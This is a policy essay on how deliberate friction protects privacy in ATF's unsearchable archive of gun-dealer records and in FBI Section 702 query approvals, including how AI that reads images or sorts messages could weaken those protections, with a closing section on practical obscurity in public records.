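A contract clause can stop an agency from combining records that it may lawfully hold, but for gun sales Congress used statutes. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) has more than a billion images of records from gun dealers that have closed, and many of them show who bought which gun. Federal law forbids ATF to search these records electronically by the buyer's name. To comply, ATF stores them as images without searchable text, and its staff look through them by eye.

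### What the law forbids

The Gun Control Act of 1968 left sales records with the dealers. A licensed dealer writes the buyer's name and the gun's serial number on a form, keeps it, and gives ATF the details when the agency is tracing a gun. Dealers hand over the records themselves only when they go out of business with no successor. This gave the police a way to find the buyer of a gun used in a crime without giving the government a list of owners.

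In 1978 ATF proposed that gun dealers report most of their sales every quarter. The reports would not have named buyers, but opponents saw them as the start of a national registry. Congress blocked the plan by adding a rider to ATF's budget that barred the agency from spending money on "consolidating or centralizing" dealers' records. Congress renewed the rider every year and made it permanent in 2011.

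The best-known restriction is section 926(a) of title 18, which Congress added in the Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986. Under this section, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Federal Gun Registry Prohibitions and ATF Record Retention Requirements* (2024), no new rule or regulation may require dealers to send their records to a government facility, or require that "any system of registration" of guns, owners or sales be established. The Senate's version would also have stopped ATF from keeping closed dealers' records in one place or entering them into a computer, but Congress dropped that part.

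Two later laws cover particular sets of records:

- A 1996 rider, now also permanent, forbids ATF to spend money on retrieving closed dealers' records electronically "by name or personal identification code".
- The Brady Act of 1993, which led to the FBI's background checks on gun buyers, forbids the government to build a registry from those checks, except of people whom the law bars from having guns. A separate provision makes the FBI destroy identifying details of approved buyers within 24 hours.

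Supporters of these laws feared that a list of owners would one day help a government confiscate their guns. Gun Owners of America still makes this argument, and Pratt's (2026) *Written Testimony* to the Senate has a section headed "Registration to Confiscation". According to Schlangen (2026), in *Congress Banned a Gun Registry; AI Inference May Render the Prohibition Obsolete*, Congress acted in 1986 because it thought the capability itself too dangerous, not because of any documented misuse of a registry. The ban has never covered every gun, however. ATF keeps a searchable registry of machine guns, silencers and short-barrelled shotguns under a 1934 law, and several states have their own registries.

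### Tracing one gun

In its 2016 audit *Firearms Data*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, describes what happens after police find a pistol at the scene of a shooting.

1. The police send the maker's name and the serial number to ATF's National Tracing Center in West Virginia, usually through a website.
2. A computer checks the number against the databases that the centre is allowed to keep, such as reports of people who bought two or more handguns within five business days. A match there can supply the buyer's name at once.
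3. If nothing matches, an analyst asks the maker where the pistol went. Some makers and wholesalers let analysts search their sales records by serial number. Others reply by phone, fax or email, and the law gives them 24 hours.
4. The maker names a distributor, and the distributor names a shop.
5. The shop finds the form and tells the analyst who bought the pistol.

The trace normally ends with the first retail buyer. If that buyer later sold the pistol privately, detectives have to find the next owner themselves.

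In more than a third of requests, at least one business in the chain has closed, and the analyst has to search the images. An index lists them by the dealer's licence number, and staff sort them roughly by date. The analyst opens the batches from the likely months and skims the pages, sometimes thousands of them, until the serial number appears. In 2016 GAO reported that the index included serial numbers for only about 1 per cent of the records, although *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable* (Parsons, 2026) describes the archive as searchable by serial number.

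The centre completed 372,992 traces in the 2015 fiscal year, 134,226 of them with the help of these images. In 2024 it conducted 614,995 traces, of which 464,325 identified a buyer. Schlangen cites an August 2022 NBC News report that a routine trace then took two weeks.

ATF deliberately keeps the archive hard to use. It scans paper records as images and does not apply optical character recognition, the software that turns images of words into searchable text. When a dealer going out of business sends electronic files, ATF converts those into images too. Steven Dettelbach, then ATF's director, said on television in 2024 that his agency was Adobe Acrobat's only customer that paid "to take out search function".

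By November 2021 ATF held about 921 million records from closed dealers and had digitised 94 per cent of them, or about 866 million. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, gives 1.3 billion images for June 2025 and says about 6.8 million more records arrive each month. Vespa (2026), in *GOP Congressman Wants to Know Why the ATF Essentially Has a Gun*, put the total at 1.4 billion in October. These are not counts of guns or owners, since one image can list several guns and one gun can take up several images. ATF told GAO that it did not know how many guns the archive covered.

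Paging by hand slows a search for all the guns a person has bought far more than it slows a trace. An analyst running a trace who knows the dealer and the approximate date might look through 3,000 pages, which would take 50 minutes at one page a second. Someone searching for a person's purchases wouldn't know which dealers to start with, and looking through all 1.3 billion images at the same speed would take one person about 180 years of full-time work. The burden therefore meets Ohm and Frankle's first condition, separating good uses from bad, but only as long as people do the reading.

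### What the auditors found

Three members of Congress asked GAO whether ATF was obeying the rider against centralising records. ATF had 25 data systems related to firearms, and 16 contained information about retail buyers. GAO examined four that analysts use to trace guns.

| System | Contents | Traces completed with it, fiscal 2015 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-Business Records Imaging System | Images of closed dealers' records | 134,226 | Complied |
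| Access 2000 | Sales records of makers, importers and wholesalers, searchable by serial number | 130,982 | Complied for active companies but not for closed ones |
| Multiple Sales | Reports of people who bought several guns within five business days | 15,164 | Complied, but ATF had kept some names beyond its own two-year limit |
| Firearm Recovery Notification Program | Guns that ATF agents suspect of involvement in crime | 110 | Complied, except for a border programme of 2007–2009 |

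Under Access 2000, an active company keeps its records on a server at its own premises and can withdraw them at any time. From 2000, whenever a participating company closed, ATF put its data on a single server at the tracing centre. ATF analysts searched this server only by exact serial number, which was faster than using the images. But officials admitted that ATF could have reconfigured the server to search any field, including those with buyers' details. No statute authorised the arrangement, and ATF accepted that it had broken the rider. It moved the records into the image archive and deleted the searchable copies in March 2016.

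In the border programme, inspectors recorded certain types of used guns at pawnshops and similar dealers near Mexico, whether or not anyone suspected a crime. They did not record buyers. ATF's lawyers concluded in 2009 that the programme violated the rider, and the agency stopped it but kept the data until 2016. Only 373 of the guns, about 3 per cent, appeared in a trace.

The image archive is much larger than either of these collections, yet GAO found that it complied with the rider. GAO asked whether each collection served a task that Congress had given ATF and went no further than the task required, rather than treating the rider as a ban on all centralisation. A statute requires dealers who close to send in their records, and the archive stored buyers' names as images that could not be searched by text. GAO had approved the archive's microfilm predecessor in 1996 for much the same reasons.

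Both breaches began as attempts to trace guns faster, and the server was in use for about fifteen years before the auditors questioned it. A spending rider is weak protection if nobody checks how an agency stores its files.

### Complaints from both sides

In a February 2026 letter, Cloud (2026) and other members of Congress called the archive an "illegal, digital, searchable gun registry". The word "searchable" is not quite right, because the auditors watched staff skim images by hand. Cloud's office estimated in a press release, *Congressman Michael Cloud Demands Response from ATF on Illegal National Gun Registry*, that the archive could hold 1.1 billion records, and claimed that a total of that size would directly violate section 926(a). That claim is not quite right either, because the section sets no limit on the number of records.

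The better complaint is that the protection is so easy to remove. ATF already has the names, and Schlangen describes the ability to search them as "a configuration setting away". That understates the work a little, because ATF would have to run text recognition on more than a billion images, but this is an ordinary computing job, and the gun owners concerned would probably not know it had happened. The safeguard is a software feature that ATF pays to leave out, and outsiders cannot inspect it as they can the IEX stock exchange's coil of cable.

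Police and gun-control groups object to the slowness. Mone (2023), in *ATF handcuffed by archaic records system*, reported on staff sorting through paper at an agency that is not allowed to have an electronic database of guns. Delay matters because the buyer's name is often a recent lead. Half of the guns traced to a buyer between 2017 and 2021 had been sold in the three and a half years or so before police recovered them. But the number of traces the centre completes is better documented than the number of investigations a two-week wait has damaged.

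Some of this delay may be unnecessary even under present law. The microfilm system that GAO approved in 1996 had a computerised index that included serial numbers. ATF could have software read each image and save only the serial number and the image's location. An analyst could then go straight to the right page, but searching for a person would take as much work as before. GAO's reasoning seems to allow this, although gun-rights groups would probably regard such an index as a partial registry. Much of the effort of finding a serial number is closer to sludge than to the protective friction that makes it hard to find a name.

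### When AI can read the pictures

Schlangen, a law student at the University of Denver, argues that the parties to the dispute overlook what AI can now do. Modern AI models can read a scanned form, including handwriting, without a separate text-recognition program. They can therefore extract every name and serial number even if there is no search function for an analyst to type a name into.

Schlangen acknowledged that processing hundreds of millions of images would take a lot of computing and produce errors, but expected the cost to keep falling. At an assumed price of a tenth of a cent per image, a model could read all 1.3 billion for $1.3 million. Transcribing them by hand, at a minute each, would take about 10,800 years of full-time work. Once the images were transcribed, each search would cost almost nothing.

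The paper's more ambitious claim is that the government might not need the archive at all. It could combine multiple-sale reports, past traces, ballistic images and other records to infer who probably owns a gun. The paper likens this to the mosaic theory of location tracking. Schlangen lists three capabilities that would amount to a registry:

- entering a person's name and learning which guns that person probably owns
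- listing the probable gun owners in an area or group
- going from a particular gun to its probable owner without ATF's manual tracing process

As Schlangen says, there is no public evidence that ATF does any of this with AI. The worry comes from the direction of federal policy. In July 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said AI models would over time ingest all the data the government has. He did not mention gun records.

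### A database or a capability?

Whether AI would make the ban obsolete depends on what the ban covers. Schlangen argues that a repeatable process for linking people to guns is a "system of registration" even if nobody stores the results, which is plausible. But Schlangen also reads section 926(a) as forbidding any registry to exist, whatever its form, and this goes beyond the text, which limits what a "rule or regulation" may require. An official who used a model to search the images without issuing a regulation would not obviously violate the section. GAO seems to have read it similarly, since it noted that no regulations governed Access 2000 or the database of suspect guns.

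Courts have said little about the ban. In *NRA v. Reno* (2000), a federal appeals court allowed the government to keep background-check records for six months for audits. According to Schlangen, the court thought these records were too limited to count as a registry. A new challenge might go differently because the image archive covers decades of sales, and since 2024 judges have not had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The challenger would still have to show that the ban's words "rule or regulation" cover the archive.

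The 1996 rider deals with AI better than the more famous section does, because it forbids electronic retrieval by name without mentioning the format of the records. A model that looks through pictures of records for a named person is retrieving information electronically by name. The search that gun owners fear most is therefore already unlawful for closed dealers' records, even when AI does it. But AI makes the rider easier to break and a breach harder to detect, because an auditor might find only a model with access to the files and no suspicious server.

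The rider also has gaps. It may not cover a request to list everyone in a county who bought a rifle, because such a request contains no name or identification code. It does not cover inferences from other data, because it protects only the records that dealers hand over when they go out of business. The older rider against centralising records might cover some of these uses, but it too applies only to dealers' records.

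To close such gaps, Schlangen proposes a test of "functional equivalence". A system would be illegal if it gave the government any of the three capabilities reliably and at scale, however it stored the data. This would cover methods that nobody has invented yet, but it has two problems. First, ATF's lawful tracing already leads from a gun to its first buyer hundreds of thousands of times a year. Second, the paper exempts the manual process, so paging through the images to find an answer would be legal for a person but illegal for a model. This distinction would preserve inefficiency without protecting anyone from a search by name.

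The other problem is that any agency with the images and a general-purpose AI model that reads pictures could search for names, even if it never did. A strict ban on the capability would therefore force ATF to give up either the images or the model. Auditors can inspect a database or a log of searches, but they would find it much harder to establish what a general model could do if someone asked. It would be more practical for Congress to extend the 1996 rider to lists and inferences and require a record of every query. The rules for messages intercepted under Section 702, a foreign-surveillance law, regulate individual searches in a similar way. Schlangen's narrower suggestion, to keep these records out of federal AI training and data-sharing programmes, would also be easier to check.

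### The 2026 proposals

Some members of Congress would rather delete the archive. A House committee voted 29 to 25 in July 2024 to cut off its funding, but the measure did not become law. A bill introduced in January 2025 would make ATF destroy all the records.

ATF itself proposed a partial version in May 2026. Until 1985, dealers had to keep their sales records permanently. From then until 2022 they could discard records after 20 years, and since 2022 they have again had to keep them for as long as they stay in business. ATF has always kept closed dealers' records indefinitely. Its proposal in the Federal Register would require both open and closed dealers' records to be kept for only 20 or 30 years, which ATF says would ease concerns about a registry. Manufacturers and importers would still keep permanent records of the guns they make or import, because those records rarely identify a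 consumer.

Dealers could still keep their forms on paper or in an electronic format that ATF approves. The proposal also covers forms that dealers fill in when they run a background check for a private sale. They could discard these after 90 days, or after five years if the FBI refused the buyer.

Comments closed on 4 August 2026, and the rule was still a proposal in late September. Gun Owners of America does not want ATF to keep closed dealers' records at all. Lee, Frost and Mfume (2026), three House Democrats, complained that the changes appeared to follow that group's lobbying. In August the congressional Gun Violence Prevention Task Force (2026) warned that ATF's proposals, which include destroying records, would make gun crimes harder to solve.

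ATF argues that old records matter less and less. Records more than 20 years old accounted for 27 per cent of successful traces in 2014 but only 11 per cent in 2024. Parsons, writing for a site run by the gun-control group Everytown, replies that the number of traces using these records is still large. It fell only from about 56,600 to 49,900, because total successful traces more than doubled. About 20,500 of those 49,900 traces used records between 20 and 30 years old, and they are the main argument for the longer limit.

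ATF also points out that in 2021 only 1,349 traces failed because a dealer had destroyed old records. This is poor evidence for destroying the archive, because ATF kept everything it received from closed dealers even when dealers could discard their own old records. In 2024, about 48,300 traces relied on archived records more than 20 years old. The loss would at least be gradual, since the retention period for archived records would start when ATF received them. A form from 1995 that arrived in 2020 would be kept until 2040 even under the shorter limit.

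Deleting old records protects owners more reliably than leaving out a search function, because no later official can reverse it, but the police would also lose those leads permanently. Deletion would not protect most of the people in the archive. ATF estimates that 500 million of the images are more than 20 years old, which leaves about 800 million newer ones for a model to read. The people named in those are the most likely to still own the gun and live at the address on the form.

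## Typed and approved searches of intercepted messages under Section 702

Congress forbade ATF to search closed dealers' records by name, to protect gun owners. It allowed searches by name of the messages that American intelligence agencies intercept, but made those searches laborious. Before an FBI employee may search these messages for an American, he has to type out why he expects to find foreign intelligence, and a lawyer has to approve the search. This is a mandatory human step, a rule that forbids an act until a person has done or approved part of it. The computers could run the searches without this step. In 2021 the FBI ran nearly three million searches for Americans, some by accident.

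### How Americans' messages get into the store

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets the government collect the emails, calls and texts of foreigners abroad without a warrant. American communications companies must hand over the messages. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the intelligence agencies' rules once a year but does not approve each target. The agencies may not target Americans, here meaning citizens, permanent residents and most American companies. But when a foreign target writes to an American, the agencies collect the American's replies too.

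The FBI receives messages only from targets relevant to its own full national security investigations, about 3 per cent of all targets in 2025. Its staff search the messages by name, phone number, email address or other term. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, is the fullest public account of these searches. Each search must be intended to find foreign intelligence, be reasonably likely to find it based on specific facts, and use terms narrow enough to avoid bringing up much else. Officials call a search for an American a "U.S. person query", while critics call it a backdoor search because the government would have needed a court order to intercept that American's messages directly.

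### The steps, and how people got round them

In 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's repeated improper searches violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) already made their analysts write down a reason for searching for an American, but the FBI did not. It also had a tool that ran a whole list of names as one batch with one justification, so a single bad decision could produce thousands of unlawful searches. Over the next six years the FBI and Congress added these steps:

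| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Users must give a reason before they see the results of a search for an American, but they can pick one from a menu |
| June to August 2021 | The systems leave out Section 702 messages unless the user chooses to include them |
| June 2021 | An FBI lawyer must approve any batch of 100 or more searches |
| Autumn 2021 | Users must type the reason in their own words |
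| March 2022 | The deputy director must approve searches for politicians and journalists |
| June 2023 | Employees who are repeatedly negligent face escalating penalties |
| September 2023 | Users must type the reason before the search runs, and a lawyer must approve every batch |
| April 2024 | A lawyer must approve every search for an American, except where life or safety is at risk |

The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act added the last step and wrote most of the earlier ones into law. It allows either a supervisor or a lawyer to approve an ordinary search, but the FBI has so far required a lawyer's approval.

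The early versions of this safeguard were weak. After the FBI introduced the menu of reasons, its staff still searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign in one batch, and for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020 in another. The court doubted that choosing from a menu counted as a written statement of facts. When the FBI replaced the menu with a blank box, some users found ways to read the results without filling it in, so the FBI now puts the box before the search. One employee labelled an American as a foreigner to avoid the box.

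### What the counts show

The government publishes an estimate of the FBI's searches for Americans for each year ending in November.

| Year to November | Searches for Americans | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | +248% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | −96% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

This is close to a natural experiment because one agency searched the same kind of data while the effort per search increased in stages, but the figures have several flaws.

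The 2021 total is unusual because early that year the FBI ran large batches of searches for one investigation into foreign hackers who were attacking American infrastructure. These searches account for the vast majority of that year's rise of 2.1 million. The count was still 86 per cent lower in 2022 than in 2020.

The method of counting also changed. The FBI originally reported up to 3.4 million searches for 2021 and around 200,000 for 2022. According to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, the published number now approximates how many Americans the FBI searched for, not how many searches it ran. The government seems to have recalculated the earlier years in the table on the new basis, so the table's figures are roughly comparable. Comparing the old 200,000 for 2022 with the 57,094 for 2023 overstates the decline.

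The most serious flaw is that some searches went uncounted. A filter for foreign targets' messages in the FBI's main system let agents list the people in contact with a target, choose one and read that person's messages. Agents could single out an American this way, just as they could by typing her name, but they did not have to give a reason or get approval, and the system kept no record. Justice Department lawyers noticed the filter in August 2024 and had the FBI switch it off in early 2025. The FBI restored it later that year, after changing it to treat each use as a search. The lawyers thought most of the unrecorded searches would probably have met the legal standard, because each one narrowed an earlier search, but they had no data to check. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) likewise described the filter as a way to narrow a search, and said nobody had at first regarded this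 as a separate search. Even so, the true totals for 2024 and 2025 are unknown, and some of the decline could have come from agents using the filter instead of typing a name.

The effects of the individual steps are also hard to separate, because several were introduced close together. The court and the FBI's own staff attributed the sharp fall in late 2021 mainly to a new default that required users to opt in to searching the intercepted messages. Previously, anyone who searched several FBI databases at once also searched those messages unless they remembered to exclude them. The FBI had chosen that default so that agents would not miss a threat. Requiring one extra click therefore seems to have removed more searches than all the forms and legal reviews that followed, probably because many users had never meant to search the messages.

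The 90 per cent fall in 2024 is better evidence that effort deters deliberate searches. But the accounting year began in December 2023, more than four months before Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for an American. The FBI had also tightened its rules on typed reasons and batch searches shortly before the accounting year began.

### Fewer unlawful searches

Congress asked the inspector general to find out whether the steps had worked. Justice Department lawyers had examined about 9,089 searches for Americans from the year after the 2024 act and judged 127 of them, or 1.4 per cent, noncompliant. (This total is higher than the published count for 2024 partly because it includes repeats of the same search.) Of the 127, 68 failed the legal standard itself:

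- 37 contained a typing error. The FBI has no factual reason to search for a misspelt name or a wrong number, and the mistake could bring up a stranger's messages.
- 13 were broader than they should have been, in most cases because the user forgot to apply a limit that the lawyer had approved.
- 18 lacked enough facts to justify the search.

In most of the other 59 cases, the user had not gotten a lawyer's approval. Almost half of those lapses happened in the first two months of the new rule.

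The share of reviewed searches that failed the legal standard fell from about 9.4 per cent in 2021 to 3.1 per cent in 2022 and less than 1 per cent in the year after the act. The inspector general did not try to measure the effect of each step separately but singled out several as effective. The opt-in default had a major effect because it prevented accidental searches. Typing a reason probably made users think about the standard, and it gave auditors something to check. The approval rule for batches had the clearest result. Between 2019 and 2021, batches produced tens of thousands of noncompliant searches. Since September 2023, when a lawyer's approval became mandatory for every batch, reviewers have found two that failed the standard. Staff also ran far fewer batches, down from 51 in the spring of 2022 to at most ten in any quarter since late 2023.

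The compliance rate is limited evidence because the inspector general relied on the Justice Department's judgments and did not re-examine individual searches. The rate also covers only searches that users labelled as being for Americans. In checks of about 11,000 searches labelled as being for foreigners, the department's lawyers found 66 that were for Americans, most of which had escaped the approval rule because they were mislabelled.

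Even less is known about refusals, because the FBI does not keep a record of the requests it turns down. Paul Abbate, the deputy director until January 2025, said that he read each sensitive request in detail, sent some back and declined several. Another witness remembered two or three refusals. Requests sometimes waited for weeks or months. The inspector general recommended that the FBI start recording refusals and suggested a spreadsheet. The FBI replied that this would take resources without protecting anyone's privacy.

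The inspector general has the better argument. A human witness protects people only if he sometimes refuses, and without the refusals an auditor cannot tell a careful official from one who approves requests without examining them. The question is becoming more important because sensitive searches rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). The board is an independent federal agency, but its staff wrote this report, and a board with a quorum never voted on it.

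### Searches that agents may no longer run

The steps add work to useful searches as well as abusive ones. Several officials told the inspector general that agents were no longer running searches they ought to run and that the FBI could miss a threat as a result. Some witnesses said the "juice is not worth the squeeze". An agent has to fill in a long form, find a lawyer and perhaps answer questions from two sets of auditors weeks later, and many searches return nothing.

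Agents also worry about discipline, and some call the penalties "FISA jail", after the initials of the surveillance act. The FBI appears to punish honest mistakes rarely. It had decided more than 800 cases by November 2024 and found negligence in six. But *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, states that anyone involved in a noncompliant search immediately loses access to the raw intercepts while the FBI reviews the matter. The inspector general reported that the FBI sometimes waives the suspension for minor errors such as typing mistakes, but that some employees had waited months for a decision.

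Still, the evidence that the FBI has lost useful searches is weak. None of the employees who run searches said that they had held back themselves, only that they had heard colleagues did. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has studied why searches declined, and the inspector general named no threat that the FBI had missed. The board's staff shared the concern and said that searches for Americans had helped stop several threats to life and infrastructure since 2023, but those cases do not show that the searches the FBI did not run would have been useful.

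One field office, however, has required a typed reason and a lawyer's approval for every search of the messages since June 2023, including searches for foreigners. Its staff told the inspector general that the work was not unreasonable and that agents liked the "top cover", the protection of being able to prove later why they had searched.

If useful searches have stopped, this has probably harmed some Americans whom the FBI would have helped. The fact sheet classes 786 of the searches in 2025 as searches for victims, such as a company that foreign hackers might be attacking. The approval rule slows these searches as much as searches for suspects, so although it protects suspects, it is mostly an obstacle to helping victims.

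### A lawyer or a judge

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, wants a judge to approve these searches instead. Its article in Just Security argues that review by a neutral magistrate is the core of the Fourth Amendment and that an agency cannot provide it by policing itself. When the FBI reported more than 200,000 searches a year, officials said that a warrant requirement would overwhelm the courts. The article argues that the low counts now weaken that objection. Most of the proposed bills would also let the FBI check first whether the American had been in contact with a target, which by the government's statistics would remove between 62 and 98 per cent of the applications. At the 2025 count, that would leave judges with about 150 to 2,800 applications a year.

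The Brennan Center adds that a warrant would ease agents' fear of discipline. A judge would refuse an application if the agent's reasons were too weak, and the FBI could drop some of its internal checks.

The intelligence agencies reply that warrants would slow urgent investigations and stop analysts from following hunches, as Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reports. Defenders of the present system also point to the high compliance rate. Courts disagree about whether searching messages the government already holds lawfully needs separate scrutiny under the Fourth Amendment. The surveillance court has held that it does not, because the rules on targeting, searching and deleting protect Americans well enough. In 2019 the federal appeals court in New York, relying partly on *Carpenter*, held that each search must be reasonable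 in itself, and the trial judge then found the searches in that case unconstitutional. In 2024 the House of Representatives rejected a warrant requirement by a single vote.

The Brennan Center has answered the objection about volume, but the objection about hunches is harder to answer. An FBI agent now needs facts that make a search reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. The bills would allow, as one alternative, an order under the older part of the surveillance act, which requires probable cause to believe that the person is a foreign power or its agent. A company under attack by hackers would not meet that test. The bills contain exceptions for security needs, and how much a warrant requirement would hinder investigations depends largely on how Congress drafts those exceptions.

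### Sorting by machine, retrieving by hand

Both sides of the warrant debate assume that a person decides to search and then reads the results. AI can do much of the work between those two steps. In 2023 the surveillance court approved NSA rules that distinguish "processing" from a query. Processing includes any action that a machine starts in order to identify, label or organise messages. If the action shows the information to a person, or if the machine itself uses the information, it must instead meet the rules for a query.

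The court reasoned that an American loses privacy when somebody retrieves or uses her messages, not when a computer arranges them. Under this reasoning, harm does not require a human reader. An algorithm that put an American on a no-fly list would harm her even if nobody had read her messages. In 2024 the court approved a CIA tool that mines messages as they arrive. An analyst has to choose to use it, and it returns only information related to the analyst's search terms.

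According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, a person must in practice start and justify each retrieval. The law requires a factual reason before anyone searches the intercepted messages, and the note argues that current AI systems would struggle to give one without looking at the messages first. That argument is already doubtful, because an AI agent could read an open case file and write that a phone number appears in a suspect's contacts without touching the intercepts. If a person must still start the search, that is because the agencies' rules and the court require it.

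The note proposes human observability as the test for such systems. On this view, information inside an automated system is inert, however much the system sorts it. Legal scrutiny should begin when the information becomes observable, either because a person sees it or because the machine does something with visible effects. The test determines only when scrutiny starts, not whether a search is reasonable. The note builds on Kerr's argument that courts tie intrusions on privacy to human observation, although Kerr excluded AI queries from his analysis.

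Unlike Schlangen's capability test for gun records, observability gives auditors something they can inspect, a log of retrievals. But it ignores the labour involved. AI removes most of that labour at the sorting stage, and this approach doesn't require anyone to justify the sorting.

### What the step still protects

Suppose a lawyer approves a search for a businesswoman's email address, and it finds 600 messages in three languages. Without AI, an agent might need days to read them and would probably skip whatever had nothing to do with the case. If software has already translated, linked and summarised everything, the same search could give the agent an account of her contacts, her debts and her illness within seconds. The FBI would record one search either way, so the number of searches, which both sides treat as a measure of intrusion, would be a poor guide to how much the government learns.

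Other rules would have to provide more of the protection. Agencies must delete irrelevant information about Americans when they find it, and must usually mask Americans' names before sharing the rest. A summary of the woman's illness would normally be irrelevant. But these rules apply mostly after someone has seen the information, and no lawyer approves each thing the agent reads.

Searching by meaning creates another gap. The *Texas Law Review* note suggests that the agencies' classified tools resemble search engines with language models, which can match a question to messages that share none of its words. The approval rule applies to search terms that are likely to identify an American. An agent could describe a kind of person, such as anyone who has offered a target money, and find Americans without naming one. The agent would still need a foreign intelligence purpose, but perhaps not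 a lawyer's approval. The gun-records rider has a similar gap, since it forbids searches by name but may not cover lists.

Typed reasons may also become easier to produce. The FBI has built a training tool called "Query Assistant" that scores a proposed search as low, medium or high risk. Its developers were considering using machine learning to help users write their justifications. This would reduce mistakes and perhaps bring back useful searches. But the inspector general valued the typed reason because it made people think before they searched, and they have less need to think if software drafts it for them.

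There is no public evidence that the FBI runs AI of this kind on its Section 702 messages. Its main system may be too old to support it. Witnesses called the system "ancient" and "clunky", and the FBI plans to replace it but has not set a date. Until then, the system's unplanned inefficiency adds to the inefficiencies Congress chose. But the old system also cannot accommodate built-in approval forms or a safe place to practise searches.

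### The March 2026 ruling on filters

The distinction between sorting and searching has already caused problems with much simpler software. On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court renewed its approval of the programme for a year, but the judge objected to the filtering tools that the FBI, the NSA and other agencies use. The opinion remains secret and is known only through press reports. Nextgov/FCW confirmed the objection with a source, but could not confirm a *New York Times* report that the court had ordered the agencies to redesign the tools. The judge reportedly held that filtering the results of a search for a foreigner down to one American's messages amounts to a search for that American.

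The government had until 16 April to appeal or fix the problem. The Brennan Center, relying on the same press coverage, says the FBI had been using a second filter similar to the one it switched off in 2025, this time apparently with the Justice Department's approval. If so, the compliance figures for 2025 may leave out another set of searches. The American Prospect (2026) reports that a congressional committee asked the government to release the opinion within 15 days. The opinion was still secret on 29 October, when Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the government of breaking the law by withholding it.

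If the reports are accurate, an agent who asks a language model to summarise one American's part in a set of results is doing what the drop-down filter did, so he would need a typed reason and a lawyer's approval. That requirement would restore some of the protection that automatic sorting removes, but it may not cover a summary of all the results that happens to describe the same American.

### The lapse of the law

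Section 702 is the only major part of the surveillance act with an expiry date, so Congress must reconsider it every few years. In 2026 Congress could not agree on reforms and kept the programme going with short extensions. *Spy Power Extension Fails as Conservatives Demand Privacy Reforms* (McKinnon, 2026) reports that the House rejected another extension on 11 June by 218 votes to 198. The law expired at the end of the next day, for the first time since 2008.

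Accounts differ on why the extension failed. The Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026) says that talks collapsed over President Trump's choice of an acting intelligence director. *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* blames Democrats.

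The surveillance continued after the lapse. The court's March approval runs until March 2027, and EPIC notes that it remains in force without the statute. The companies that supply the messages might still resist, since two of them warned privately in 2024 that they would stop complying if the law expired.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the expiry automatically repealed all of the act's Title VII, including the approval requirements that Congress had added in 2024. The FBI rules that the court approved that year contain the same requirements, so the FBI should still have to follow them as long as the court's approval lasts. The Justice Department's duty to audit every search for an American was due to end in April 2026 anyway. The inspector general had urged the department to continue the audits whether or not the law required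 them.

After the November elections, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, two senior Democrats on intelligence matters, pressed to renew Section 702 before the new Congress meets (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Baratta expected the incoming Democratic majority to reform the programme if it made the decision. The timing of the vote may therefore determine whether a judge or only an FBI lawyer reads the reason an agent types for a search.

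## Public records that are open but hard to gather

Court files and company registers are often public, and visitors usually don't have to explain why they want to read them. The people named in them still had some protection, because the records were spread across many offices and somebody had to travel there to read them. Lawyers call this protection practical obscurity.

### A criminal record made of public parts

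The main American authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A CBS News correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press had asked the FBI for the criminal records of four members of the Medico family. Pennsylvania's crime commission believed that organised crime figures dominated the family's company, which had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released three of the men's records after they died, but refused to release Charles Medico's.

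The FBI held such records, known as rap sheets, on more than 24 million people. A rap sheet lists someone's arrests, charges, convictions and time in prison, and the FBI normally kept it until the person turned 80. Most of these events also appear in public files, usually at a courthouse. The journalists asked only for what was already on the public record, and argued that Medico had almost no privacy interest in it.

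The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold law-enforcement records if releasing them could reasonably be expected to cause an "unwarranted invasion of personal privacy". All nine justices decided that the FBI could refuse, although two did not join the majority's reasoning. Justice John Paul Stevens saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. He reasoned that nobody would have needed the Act to get the summary if it had been freely available. He added that a computer keeps what people would otherwise have forgotten. Similarly, 47 states restricted access to such summaries even though the individual events were public.

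The Court gave no weight to the journalists' purpose, because the Act gives every requester the same right. If CBS could have Medico's record, so could an employer, a landlord, a lender or a suspicious neighbour. The Act also exists to show citizens what their government is doing, and a private person's convictions reveal little about that. In the lower court, Judge Kenneth Starr had pointed out that federal agencies also hold copies of birth certificates, divorce decrees and mortgage records, and that under the opposite rule they might have to release anyone's to anybody who asked.

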